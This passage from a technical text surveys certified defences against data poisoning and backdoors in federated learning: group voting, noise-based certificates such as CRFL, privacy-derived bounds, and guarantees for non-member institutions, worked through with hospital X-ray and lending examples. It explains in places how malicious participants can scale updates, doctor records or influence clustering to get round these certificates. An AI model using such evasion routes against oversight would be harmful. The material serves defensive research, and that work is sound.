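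With 50 training images per participant and 20 groups, their mixed groups kept certified accuracy above 80% against five malicious participants, while random groups did so against only two. The random groups' results also varied more between trials, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points against four attackers, compared with about one point for the mixed groups. Grouping similar participants together gave an accuracy of only 26.7% even without an attack, because no model had learned all ten digits.

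Single-participant groups did badly for the same reason. Nakada and colleagues measured the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the number of attackers. With 500 training images per participant, the area was 853 for 20 mixed groups and 21 for 100 single-participant groups. One shared model scored 47, although it had almost no protection against even one attacker. Hospitals that all see both pneumonia and clear lungs should lose less, but these experiments are still a reason to spread scanner types and patient populations across the groups.

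Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can change its update to influence which cluster it joins. This could also move honest participants between clusters, so one attacker might affect several models, while the formula allows for only one model per attacker. The certificates therefore hold only if the attackers had no influence on the clustering. Levine and Feizi avoid this problem by assigning each record according to its own content alone, so altering one record can't move another.

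Twelve hospitals can set the groups in their contract before training, using facts that the other members can check, such as which hospitals use portable machines. They then don't need to infer their differences from updates.

### Fixed identities and repeatable training

FLCert assigns participants to groups by a hash, a fixed calculation that turns each participant's identity number into a group number. Participants can't change their identity after registration, so they can't switch groups during training. If twelve hospitals used a hash to form four groups, at least one group would be empty about one time in eight, which is another reason to set the groups by contract. The certificate also depends on proof of identity, so the contract has to prevent a hospital from joining under several names, each of which could control a different group.

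The proof also assumes that a group without dishonest members would train exactly the same model whether or not other groups were attacked. Ordinary training involves random choices, so a second run could produce a different vote on a difficult X-ray even if everyone were honest. Cao and colleagues fix the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Levine and Feizi also sort the records before training, and give each model a different seed so that the models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

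Hospitals need to make the rest of the procedure repeatable too. If a hospital loses its connection for one round and its group continues without it, the group's model changes, so the contract should say whether the group waits. The hospitals should also fix settings such as the number of rounds in advance, or have each group choose its own. If the server chose one setting for all four groups using accuracy reports from all twelve hospitals, one false report could affect every model.

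Nakada and colleagues assume an honest server. A dishonest one could alter every group's model during training, and no lead in the vote would protect against that. Separate evidence is needed to check that the server and the hospitals trained as agreed.

### Marked images

As with other poisoning certificates, a certificate for the vote on an unmarked X-ray doesn't cover the same X-ray with a backdoor mark. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting also protects against backdoors if the mark alone can't mislead models trained on sound data. In the FLCert experiments, certified accuracy was similar on marked and unmarked test inputs, probably because the marks were small. The experiments tested particular marks, so the result doesn't cover others.

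Hospitals can get a joint certificate by combining voting with randomized smoothing. Suppose ten of twelve smoothed single-hospital models predict "pneumonia", each with a certified radius of at least 0.5. If four of those ten hospitals were dishonest, the other six models would still vote for pneumonia after any pixel change within that radius. The worst result would be a six-six tie, which goes to pneumonia. The prediction is therefore certified against four dishonest hospitals and any pixel change up to 0.5 at the same time.

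This joint certificate takes a lot of computation, because the hospitals have to run 100,000 noisy copies through each of twelve models. They also have to divide the failure probability among the models, and each model has to recognise pneumonia under heavy noise after learning from only one hospital's images.

### Shared owners and suppliers

The formula counts hospitals as if each could be dishonest independently. If one company owns three of the twelve, a single decision could corrupt all three. If each model is trained on one hospital's data and the vote is 10 to 2 for "no pneumonia", this company alone could change the vote to 7 to 5. The certificate still holds, but it would not cover another dishonest hospital.

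The hospitals can reduce this risk by putting all three of the company's hospitals in the same group, where together they control only one vote. The other groups' models are then trained without data from the company's patients. This conflicts with the advice to mix different hospitals if, for example, the company owns both hospitals with portable machines. When all 220 groups of three vote, the company's hospitals can't be confined to one group, and at least one of them appears in 136 groups. The hospitals could instead count the company as one participant and form groups from the resulting ten independent parties.

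A shared supplier can affect even more groups. If eight hospitals use training software from one vendor and four use software from another, the hospitals can form only two groups that don't share a vendor. Because a tie counts as pneumonia, a 2 to 0 vote then tolerates one corrupt vendor if the answer is "pneumonia" and none if it is "no pneumonia". Protecting both answers takes at least three independent vendors. If every group starts from the same pretrained model, a corrupt supplier of that model could affect all of them.

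Lenders may share a data supplier as well as a software supplier. If every lender buys its credit histories from the same bureau, corrupt records can enter every group's training data. Lenders that plan to merge should join the same group before training starts, because moving a lender later means retraining both groups' models.

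## Certifying against altered training data by adding noise

When hospitals certify by voting, each model learns from only part of the data. If they instead add random noise during training, they can keep one shared model trained on all 240,000 images and still certify some of its answers against altered training data.

Adding noise during training means that the same data can produce many different models, some more likely than others. Suppose there is a 90% chance that training produces a model that labels an X-ray as pneumonia. If a proof shows that a hospital altering its images can change the probability of any outcome by at most 20 percentage points, that chance remains at least 70%, so pneumonia remains the majority label. The reasoning is similar to that for noisy copies of an X-ray, but here the noise is in the model. The difficulty is proving how far altered data can shift the probabilities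 over many rounds of training.

### Noise in the shared model

In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed what they describe as the first certificate of this kind for federated learning. The hospitals train as usual, and the server averages their updates. The server then measures the model's size, which is the square root of the sum of its squared parameters. If the size exceeds a limit ρ, the server shrinks all the parameters in proportion (clipping). It then adds a separate Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every parameter and sends out the noisy model for the next round.

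After the last round, the server clips the model and makes 1,000 noisy copies of it, which vote on every X-ray. This technique, parameter smoothing, needs only one training run, whereas *RAB* trains a separate model on each noisy copy of the data. But because the same copies are used for every X-ray, one unlucky set can produce many wrong certificates at once.

The proof follows the attack through training. Doctored records change one hospital's gradients, which moves the averaged model by at most some distance d. Once the server has added noise, the sound model and the poisoned one are two Gaussian clouds whose centres are at most d apart. A standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is d²/2σ² for such clouds. Later honest rounds treat both clouds in the same way, which can't increase the divergence. If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of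 the top answer and the runner-up, the top answer survives any divergence up to

m = −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

The certified radius is the largest permitted change to each doctored record. If R hospitals attack in the same way, it is

radius = σ / (R × L × a) × √(m / 2c)

L is the most a gradient can change per unit of change to a record. The attacker's strength, a, is the product of five numbers: the attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which it multiplies its update, its number of local training steps, the learning rate, and the share of doctored records in each batch. The factor c is the share of the divergence that remains after the later honest rounds.

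For example, twelve hospitals with equal weights might train a logistic regression, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. One hospital alters 5% of its records, takes 30 local steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and multiplies its update by ten. With σ at 0.01 and ρ at 3, L is 4.12 and c is almost 1. If all 1,000 copies agree, the confidence bounds on the two shares are 94.1% and 5.9%, and the radius is 1.19. The table shows how the radius depends on each setting.

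| One setting changed | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| Twice the noise, vote still unanimous | 2.38 |
| Vote of 800 to 200 | 0.50 |
| Two attacking hospitals | 0.60 |
| Attacker's weight 25% instead of 8.3% | 0.40 |
| Update multiplied by 80 instead of 10 | 0.15 |
| All the attacker's records doctored | 0.06 |

### Loans and handwriting

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL with logistic regression on three datasets. The first was 1.8 million Lending Club loans with nine possible outcomes. They say they divided the loans by US state, but they list 20 participants in their settings. The other two were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters. MNIST also had 20 participants, and EMNIST had 50. They used 1,000 noisy models and a failure probability of 0.001 for each prediction.

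In the loan attack, one participant raised two features that count seriously overdue accounts and relabelled the altered records as loans that did not meet the credit policy but were fully repaid. The change had a total size of 0.1, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. With these settings and equal weights, the formula gives a radius of about 0.52 for a unanimous vote.

More training noise allowed larger radii but lowered accuracy. Adding participants also increased the radius, because each attacker had less weight. The radius was much larger when the server used RFA, an averaging rule that gives outlying updates less weight. However, that result depends on the weight RFA gave to this particular attack. An attacker whose update looked more ordinary might keep more weight, which would make the radius smaller.

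### What the radius leaves out

The proof requires a convex loss, which means roughly that the training error has a single valley. Two models that train on the same data then can't move apart. Logistic regression meets this condition, so lenders could use it, but the hospitals' neural network does not. The hospitals could freeze a pretrained network and train only a final logistic layer on its outputs. The radius would then apply to changes in those outputs, so they would need a separate bound on how much the network amplifies a change to the pixels.

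The experiments also set L for attacks that alter features but not labels, although the attackers changed both. With L at 4.12, a pattern of size 0.1 changes the gradient by at most 0.41. Changing the label of a record whose features have a total size of only 1 changes the gradient by 1.41. The published radii therefore cover the pattern but not the false label, which can do more damage. Xie and colleagues say that a different L could cover label changes.

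The server also has to guess the attacker's settings, such as how much a malicious hospital scales up its update. CRFL clips the averaged model, not each hospital's update, so it doesn't limit this scaling. If the server assumes a factor of ten and the hospital uses 1,000, the true radius is a hundredth of the stated one. A malicious participant can also change its data without limit, so no finite radius covers every change it could make. This is why CRFL's certified accuracy fell to zero against a single malicious participant in the comparison by Cao and colleagues.

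The guarantee also requires all attackers to attack in the same round and behave honestly afterwards. Twelve hospitals take part in every round, so a dishonest one has no reason to stop after one. If it attacked in 200 rounds and none of the damage faded, the divergences would add up and the radius would shrink by a factor of √200, or about 14. Xie and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis for each attack, but they did not test this.

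In theory, honest rounds after the attack should increase the radius. Each round multiplies c by at most 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. In the experiments, ρ was at least 200 times σ, so this factor differs from 1 only after more than 8,000 decimal places. Xie and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to numerical problems, but exact arithmetic would make no practical difference. If ρ equalled σ, each round would leave at most 68% of the divergence, but the noise would be 89 times as large as the whole digit model, which has 7,850 parameters.

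When Xie and colleagues attacked the digit model in round 20, 40 or 60, the distance between the poisoned model and one trained without the attack shrank in later rounds. The hospitals' certificate barely accounts for this recovery.

### From privacy to robustness

Differential privacy avoids most of these assumptions. Under institution-level privacy with a limit of ε, replacing one hospital's contribution can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, whatever that hospital does. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2023) turned this limit into a certificate against poisoning.

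Before averaging, the server clips each hospital's update to a maximum size, then adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Even if a dishonest hospital multiplies its update by a million, clipping reduces it to the same maximum size that applies to every hospital. The server must be honest, and it must see each update separately to clip it, which ordinary secure aggregation would prevent.

Let p(A) be the average confidence in the top answer over all the models that training might produce, and p(B) the average confidence in the runner-up. If k hospitals are dishonest, the limit applies k times. In the worst case, p(A) falls to p(A) × e^(−kε) and p(B) rises to p(B) × e^(kε). The top answer still wins if

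k < ln(p(A)/p(B)) / 2ε

With confidences of 0.90 and 0.05, the logarithm is 2.89. If ε is 1, k must be below 1.45, so the certificate covers one dishonest hospital. If ε is 3, k must be below 0.48, so it covers none. Covering two would require ε below 0.72.

The limit on k depends on what the privacy proof counts as a single change. If the proof covers adding or removing one hospital, replacing a hospital counts as two changes, which halves the limit.

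Gaussian noise can't satisfy the limit for every outcome. It needs a small allowance δ, which the server adds to the upper bound on each probability. The condition then becomes

k < (1/2ε) × ln[(p(A)(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p(B)(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

Setting δ to 0 gives the simpler rule. Xie and colleagues set δ to about 1/N^1.1 for N participants, which is 0.0029 for 200 participants. For twelve hospitals, the same formula gives 0.065, which is too lax for most privacy purposes, so the hospitals would need a stricter δ and more noise.

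The privacy limit also bounds the average error over the random noise added in training. If models trained on unaltered data miss 5% of pneumonias on average, one dishonest hospital can raise that average to at most 13.6% when ε is 1 and δ is 0. The one model that the hospitals actually use could still miss more than 13.6%, because the limit applies only to the average.

### The cost with twelve hospitals

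To keep ε at 1 and δ at 0.00001 for a single round, the server must add noise with a standard deviation of 3.7 times the clipping limit to every parameter of the sum. If the limit is 1, the noise in each parameter of the average has a standard deviation of 0.31 after division by twelve. For the digit model with 7,850 parameters, the noise has a total size of about 27.5, while the genuine average update has a size of at most 1. With 10,000 phones, the noise would have a total size of 0.03.

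Training for 100 rounds under the same overall limit takes ten times as much noise in each round as training for one round. Large federations can add less noise by picking a few participants at random for each round, because each participant then affects only some of the rounds. This doesn't help a federation of twelve hospitals if all of them take part in every round.

Xie and colleagues tested institution-level privacy in simulations with at least 200 participants. For MNIST, 200 participants trained a model to tell zeros from ones, and the server picked 20 of them per round. With ε at 0.63, the model was 97% accurate and some predictions had certificates against about four dishonest participants. That is 2% of the federation, whereas one hospital in a federation of twelve is about 8%. Elsewhere in the paper, they report certificates against about five at an ε of 0.4, although they name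 0.63 as the best setting for this purpose.

A larger ε gave fewer certificates because ε is in the formula's denominator, but with a smaller ε the added noise made the model less certain. The best value of ε was 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, and 0.22 for judging the mood of tweets from 805 accounts. When the participants' data differed more, the certificates covered fewer attackers.

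These certificates apply to the average of many training runs, so Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate the average confidences. Even if all 1,000 digit models were completely confident, allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence would reduce the number of attackers covered from four to two. Each extra run uses the private data again, so 1,000 runs at an ε of 0.63 have a total ε of 630, a privacy guarantee far too weak to protect anyone. In one test on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues certified predictions against four attackers with a total ε of 10.15, but with only 80% confidence.

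For a wholly corrupt hospital, twelve institutions are therefore usually better off voting, which can tolerate five or six dishonest hospitals without any noise.

### Protection for single records

Record-level privacy limits the influence of one image rather than one hospital. Each hospital clips the gradient of every image and adds noise to its own training steps. If the twelve hospitals use all 240,000 images in a step and keep the same ε and δ as before, the noise in the digit model's average has a total size of about 0.005, compared with 27.5 for a round at institution level.

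The formula for k stays the same, but k now counts altered records. Each record belongs to one hospital, so the ε for the whole federation is the largest ε of any hospital, not the sum. Xie and colleagues tested this version with ten participants, which is closer to the size of the hospitals' federation. On MNIST, with ε at about 0.4, they could certify some predictions against up to about 12 poisoned records. Institution-level privacy at a similar ε covered five participants, which they estimated could hold about 1,250 poisoned records in total, but that experiment had 200 participants.

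A certificate for twelve records might cover a few wrong diagnoses or doctored scans, but not a corrupt hospital. With confidences of 0.90 and 0.05, certifying all 3,000 images at the smallest hospital would require ε below 0.0005. The proof also assumes that every hospital samples its batches and adds its noise as agreed.

### Tighter certificates

The simple rule is often too cautious. Suppose there are only two labels, "pneumonia" has a confidence of 0.95, ε is 1 and two hospitals are dishonest. Under the rule, the confidence in "pneumonia" could fall to 0.13 while the confidence in "no pneumonia" rises to 0.37. This is impossible because the two must add up to 1. Since "no pneumonia" can't exceed 0.37, "pneumonia" must be at least 0.63. The answer is therefore robust to two dishonest hospitals, although the rule certifies it against only one.

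*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends this idea. A single pair of ε and δ describes only part of the guarantee that noise provides, so the method uses the full curve, which gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. It can combine the curves for noise in training and noise on the test image into one certificate that covers a backdoor's changes to both the training data and the test image.

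The method can also combine voting with noise on the image. Suppose each of the twelve hospitals trains its own model, every model classifies many noisy copies of an X-ray (σ = 0.25), and 95% of all the votes are for pneumonia. Ignoring sampling error, the certified radius for changes to the pixels is 0.41 if every hospital is honest. It falls to about 0.37 with one dishonest hospital, 0.27 with three and 0.07 with five, and no certificate is possible with six. The hospitals can therefore use the same votes to report a radius for each number of dishonest hospitals up to five.

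The same paper identifies an error in an earlier privacy-based certificate by Liu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind *CoPur*. The earlier calculation did not account for the possibility that all the records an attacker changes land in one training batch. If 100 changed records do, they can move the batch's gradient sum up to 100 times as far as one record could. The full-curve method still certified more than a corrected version of the earlier certificate on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it also requires many trained models.

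Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in CRFL, to avoid a separate proof for every combination of attack and noise. Their procedure trains each model on a random subset of the records and adds noise to the features, the labels and the test image. It then bounds the divergence that each kind of change can cause and combines the bounds automatically.

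Random subsets help because many of them contain no altered records. If 1% of the records are altered and each model trains on 100 drawn at random, about 37% of the subsets contain none, so the alterations don't affect the models trained on them. The method groups the remaining subsets by how many altered records they contain and averages the bounds. Earlier proofs had to compare probabilities over every possible subset, which is manageable only for simple kinds of noise.

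Parameter smoothing is also used outside federated learning. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds noise to a language model's parameters and randomly changes the test text to protect against backdoors.

### Tracking every model that training could reach

Certifying with noise requires many votes and leaves a chance of error. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the range each parameter could reach, as *FullCert* does, but also covers attackers who replace a few records completely. At each step, the method bounds the gradients for every permitted change to the current batch and every model within the current range, then widens the range accordingly.

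To cover completely replaced records, training must clip each record's gradient. With 100 records per batch, a clipping limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one replaced record per batch can shift a parameter by up to 0.002 in either direction at each step. Over 1,000 steps this adds up to 2, not counting the extra uncertainty that arises because each new gradient depends on the range of possible parameter values so far.

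The ranges are wider than necessary because the method picks the worst records separately for each parameter, although no single attack could be worst for all of them. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) added a slower calculation that gives narrower ranges, using mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation technique. It also extended the method to deleted records, which could help a hospital show that removing one patient's images would leave a prediction unchanged.

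Of the methods that add noise to training, CRFL and the privacy certificates of Xie and colleagues have been tested in federated training, but only in simulation. Rose and Oprea and the two papers on parameter ranges describe training on one data set, as does the full-curve privacy method. Each hospital could draw subsets of its own records and add noise to them, but Rose and Oprea's approach would still require about 1,000 federated training runs. Using parameter ranges would require each hospital to calculate the range of its own updates, and a dishonest hospital could report a false one. The server could instead clip every update to a size of 1 and assume that one hospital in twelve sends the worst possible update. Each parameter's range would then grow by up to 0.17 in either direction per round, or about 17 over 100 rounds, which is far too wide to certify an ordinary model.

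## Certifying performance at institutions outside the federation

A thirteenth hospital, which took no part in the training, is considering buying the X-ray classifier. The hospital can certify the classifier's answers on its own X-rays, but many buyers have few labelled images or must decide before they can run a test, so they rely on the twelve members' results. Those results prove nothing about the thirteenth hospital unless some assumption connects it to the twelve.

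### Hospitals as draws from a population

The usual assumption is that the twelve members and the buyer are independent random draws from a large population of hospitals, each with its own patients, scanners and labelling habits. Each hospital's test images are also assumed to be random draws from the cases it sees.

*What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) separates two errors that arise in this model. The out-of-sample gap is the difference between a model's loss on the members' training data and its expected loss on new cases from the same members. The participation gap is the difference in expected loss between members and non-members. The paper found significant participation gaps in six federated datasets. According to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), most studies still cover only the participating members.

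*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia) uses this model to certify performance at new institutions. The server sends the finished classifier to every hospital. Each hospital returns its loss, a single number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the classifier does on the hospital's test cases. The server uses these losses to bound the share of all hospitals in the population whose loss reaches any chosen threshold.

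### What twelve losses can prove

Suppose K hospitals each test the classifier on n cases, and the accepted chance of error is δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every threshold λ at once:

share of the population with loss ≥ λ ≤ (share of tested hospitals with loss ≥ λ − s) + m

s = √(ln((K + 1)/δ) / 2n)

m = √(ln(2(K + 1)/δ) / 2K)

The margin m accounts for testing only some of the hospitals. It comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which applies to the curve showing the share of tested hospitals with losses at or above each threshold. The inequality limits how far this curve can be from the population's curve at any point, whatever the distribution of losses. The shift s accounts for the limited number of test cases. A hospital whose measured loss is slightly below λ may have a true loss above λ, so the theorem counts that hospital as failing. The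 proof combines one statement about the curve with one about each hospital, so each of the K + 1 statements may have at most a δ/(K + 1) chance of error.

At 95% confidence, m is 51 percentage points for twelve hospitals, so the theorem cannot rule out that half the population fails, even if none of the twelve comes near the threshold. Reducing m to 10 points takes about 500 hospitals. With 500 test cases per hospital, s is 7.5 points for twelve hospitals and 9.6 points for 500, because the 5% chance of error is divided among more statements.

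The twelve hospitals tested 100 images each, so s is 16.7 points. If the loss is the share of images that the classifier failed to certify, it ranges from 12% at hospital 2 to 48% at hospital 12. A buyer might ask what share of hospitals in the population have a loss of 50% or more. None of the twelve does, but hospitals 10 and 12 count as failing because their losses, 39% and 48%, are within 16.7 points of the threshold. These two are 17% of the twelve, and adding 51% gives an upper bound of 68% of all hospitals. With 500 images per hospital and the same losses, only hospital 12 would count as failing, but the bound would still be 59%.

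The theorem also bounds the population's average loss. The twelve hospitals average 22%, and the margins in the proof add 65 points, for a bound of 87%. A simpler argument lowers the bound to 57%. Each measured loss is an unbiased estimate of that hospital's true loss, so the twelve measured losses are independent draws whose expected value is the population average. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to them directly adds only 35 points to the 22%, however few images each hospital tests.

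### One threshold, fixed in advance

Much of the theorem's margin is there because the theorem covers every threshold. If the buyer and the federation agree on one threshold before the test, they can get a much stronger result.

If a share f of the population fails, the chance that twelve randomly chosen hospitals all pass is (1 − f)¹². This chance falls to 5% when f is 22%, so if all twelve pass, then with 95% confidence at most 22% of the population fails. The calculation leaves out errors in each hospital's own measurement. The federation can set aside half of the 5% for these errors and require each hospital to pass by a margin. With 500 test cases per hospital, the margin is 7.9 points and the bound rises to 26%.

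| Hospitals tested | Points the theorem adds for any threshold | Bound on the failing share if all pass one fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 51 | 22% |
| 29 | 35 | 10% |
| 59 | 26 | 5% |
| 100 | 20 | 3% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.6% |

The last column again does not account for measurement errors. It also depends heavily on every hospital passing. If one of the twelve fails, the bound rises from 22% to 34%, and if two fail, to 44%.

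The federation can also agree in advance to use the worst of the twelve results as the threshold. Hospital 12 had the worst result, certifying 52% of its images, so the federation could claim with 95% confidence that at most 22% of hospitals in the population certify a smaller share. It can't use this method to try several thresholds after seeing the results and report the one with the most attractive bound, but the theorem's wider margin allows that.

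Either way, the claim covers only a share of hospitals, and the model may fail at the hospital that buys it. Coverage guarantees instead concern the next case.

### When familiar kinds of hospital become more common

The buyer may come from another country with a different mix of hospitals. Najafi and colleagues consider two kinds of change in the population. In the first, the new population has the same kinds of hospital in different proportions.

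An f-divergence measures this change. For each kind of hospital, let α be its share in the new population divided by its share in the old one. The divergence is the average of f(α) over the old population, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(α) = α ln α gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(α) = (α − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence.

Two of the twelve members, or one in six, use portable machines. If half the hospitals in the buyer's country do, α is 3 for these hospitals and 0.6 for the others. The chi-square divergence is then

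(1/6) × (3 − 1)² + (5/6) × (0.6 − 1)² = 0.8

The server needs only one ordinary loss from each hospital. It searches for the weights α that give the highest weighted average loss without exceeding the divergence limit ε. This is a convex optimization problem, so the server can find the true maximum efficiently. For a chi-square limit, the answer has a simple form as long as no weight reaches zero:

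worst average loss = average loss + √ε × standard deviation of the hospitals' losses

In the example, the standard deviation is 10.3 points, so a limit of 0.8 lets the average loss rise from 22% to at most 31.2%. In that worst case, hospital 12 gets a weight of 3.3, hospital 10 gets 2.5 and hospital 2 gets 0.1. If the weights depended only on the type of scanner, the average would be 30.6%. The worst case is slightly higher because the limit lets the server change any hospital's weight for any reason. Class reweighting among members, by contrast, uses known target proportions.

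The 31.2% is an estimate because it doesn't account for the sampling error from testing only twelve hospitals. In the proof, the margin for this error is proportional to the largest weight any kind of hospital may receive. If that weight is 3, the margin alone is 146 percentage points for twelve hospitals, even though no loss can exceed 100%. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 5,200 hospitals.

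Najafi and colleagues prove a similar result for the share of hospitals above a threshold. With a chi-square limit of 0.8, a failing share of one in six can grow to one half. But if the original population contains no children's hospitals, for example, this method can't cover them, because reweighting can't add a kind of hospital that is missing.

### When new kinds of hospital appear

To allow for new kinds of hospital, Najafi and colleagues measure the change by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount that the points in one distribution must move to match another. They use it at two levels. The distance between two hospitals is how much one hospital's cases must change, on average, to match the other's. The distance between two populations of hospitals is how much the hospitals in one must change, on average, to match those in the other.

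For X-rays, the difference between two images could be measured by the total size of the pixel changes. If a quarter of all hospitals buy a scanner that brightens every image by one grey level, a change of size 0.88, the population moves by at most 0.22, even if no hospital had such a scanner before.

A common version of this cost is infinite for any change of label. Two hospitals with different pneumonia rates are then infinitely far apart, because some images labeled clear would have to be relabeled as pneumonia. This version can describe a new scanner but not a new mix of patients. The proof also requires the cost to have a finite maximum, so the hospitals would have to assign a finite cost to changing a label.

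Ordinary losses aren't enough for this kind of change. The server also has to ask each hospital how high its average loss could rise if its cases changed by a given amount, its budget. The server doesn't know which hospitals will change most, so it looks for the worst way to divide the total among them. In a federation of two, the answers might be:

| Budget | Worst loss at A | Worst loss at B |
|---|---|---|
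| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 34% |
| 1 | 17% | 40% |

If the average budget is 0.5, an equal split gives an average loss of 24%, giving everything to A gives 18.5%, and giving everything to B gives 25%, the worst of the three. For larger federations, the server searches for the worst average by repeated halving. It checks whether any permitted division could produce an average loss of 50%, then tries 25% or 75% depending on the result, and so on. Ten halvings determine the worst average to within 0.1 percentage points, although each may need several queries to every hospital. The search works because each hospital's worst loss rises more and more slowly as its budget grows.

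To answer a query, a hospital sets a penalty per unit of change. For each X-ray, it looks for the altered version with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty for the alteration. The average of these values, plus the per-unit penalty times the budget, is an upper limit on the hospital's worst loss. The lowest such limit over all per-unit penalties equals the worst loss. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi used this approach to train and certify models for a single population in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017).

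The difficult step is finding the worst altered X-ray. If the loss is smooth and the penalty for altering the image is high enough, there is only one maximum, and gradient ascent will find it. At lower penalties, the search can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest. The hospital then reports too low a loss, and the certificate may be wrong. A hospital can avoid this by using only high penalties, but its upper limit on the loss will be looser when the budget is large. It also can't use the share of misread images as its loss, because that share jumps when an answer flips, so it needs a smooth substitute based on the classifier's confidence.

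For this kind of change, Najafi and colleagues prove a bound only on the average loss and leave the share of failing hospitals to future work. The share is probably harder to bound because a small error in a hospital's answer barely affects the average but can push the hospital across the threshold from pass to fail. The repeated queries also release more information than a single loss. Najafi and colleagues know of no attack that recovers patient data from the answers, but they don't provide a differential privacy guarantee.

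### Tests on simulated institutions

Najafi and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,000 simulated nodes, each with 1,000 samples. They used the image datasets CIFAR-10, EMNIST, ImageNet and SVHN (house numbers). To make the nodes differ, they applied a random linear distortion to each node's images, gave each node a different mix of classes, or did both.

The experiment on an unchanged population used losses measured at 500 nodes and treated the other 500 as unseen, though an appendix gives the numbers as 100 and 400. At 95% confidence, the theorem would add 10 percentage points to the failing share with 500 measured nodes and 20 with 100. The bounds held when compared with the losses of all 1,000 nodes, but these included the measured ones, which makes the test somewhat easier than one on unseen nodes alone.

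To test reweighting, Najafi and colleagues built pairs of populations from CIFAR-10. In one pair, nodes in the first population had more high-resolution images and nodes in the second had more low-resolution ones. In another, the first population had more colourful images and the second more grey ones. The bounds held for the second population under both chi-square and Kullback–Leibler limits, and followed its true curve closely. The Wasserstein bounds also held when the nodes' images were distorted. The researchers also applied the Wasserstein method to the share of failing nodes, for which they have no proof, and found no violations.

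These experiments confirm that the calculations work when the assumptions are true. The researchers built both populations themselves and drew the nodes at random. As in Chen and colleagues' simulation, many of the CIFAR-10 nodes must have shared photographs. Real hospitals may differ in ways that no one has simulated.

### Where a shift limit could come from

The theorems take the shift limit ε as given. A buyer could try to estimate it from a public register of hospitals. If the register shows that half the hospitals in the buyer's country use portable machines, the chi-square divergence is at least 0.8. But it could be much larger, because hospitals with the same type of scanner may differ in their patients or staff. The certificate requires an upper limit on ε, but a register gives only a lower one, because grouping hospitals into broad categories cannot increase an f-divergence.

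Estimating a Wasserstein distance from images is even harder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data*, give a radius around a hospital's sample within which its true distribution lies with a chosen probability. For data with many dimensions, halving this radius requires multiplying the number of cases by 2 to the power of the number of dimensions. A loan table with 30 columns would need about a billion times as many loans, and for X-rays with 50,176 pixels the factor has over 15,000 digits. The radius also covers only sampling error at hospitals that supplied data, so it doesn't account for how a new kind of hospital might differ.

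Errors in the data increase the distance further. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) points out that outliers force engineers to choose a larger radius, which makes the result overly cautious. The paper modifies the distance so that the measured data themselves can be adjusted, subject to a penalty.

It is more practical to work backwards from the worst acceptable performance. If a buyer can accept an average loss of 30%, the example allows a chi-square limit of about 0.6, ignoring sampling error. At that limit, at most 46% of hospitals can have portable machines. If the share in the buyer's country is higher, the claim doesn't apply. A lower share doesn't guarantee that it applies, but the buyer can ask its own experts a specific question. Najafi and colleagues warn that applying their certificates without checking the assumed shift may create "a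 false sense of robustness".

If all the lenders in a consortium report losses from a year of low unemployment, no reweighting of those lenders is likely to represent a recession. The consortium could add results from earlier recessions, but each recession is only one observation, however many lenders report.

### Why members are not random draws

Hospitals choose whether to join a federation, and those that join are likely to have research staff, digital archives and money for computing. The classifier may work better there than elsewhere. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) describes a similar problem with phones. In its hypothetical example, 70% of people with expensive phones are technical users, compared with 5% of people with other phones. A model trained mainly on data from the expensive phones would suit most people badly.

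This can make a certificate wrong. If the classifier passes at 95% of teaching hospitals but only 60% of small ones, and 70% of all hospitals are small, the true failing share is 29.5%. If the twelve members are all teaching hospitals, the classifier has a 54% chance of passing at all of them, and the federation would then claim a failing share of at most 22%. Recruiting more teaching hospitals would make the error worse, because the claimed maximum would fall to 10% if the classifier passed at 29 of them.

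The members also differ from the buyer because they trained the classifier. The theorem assumes the classifier is fixed before the hospitals are sampled, but a model trained on twelve hospitals has adapted to their scanners and patients. Testing it on new patients at the same hospitals doesn't remove this advantage. *FedFA* (2023), which proposes a method for making federated training more general, left out one participant at a time and tested the model on it. The method did best on most of the unseen participants, but the gap between participants and non-participants remained significant.

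The twelve hospitals could run the same kind of test by training twelve extra models, each without a different hospital's data, and testing each on the hospital left out. This would show how well the training procedure works at a new hospital. But none of these models is the one for sale, and any two of them share most of their training data, so the 22% bound doesn't carry over to the finished classifier.

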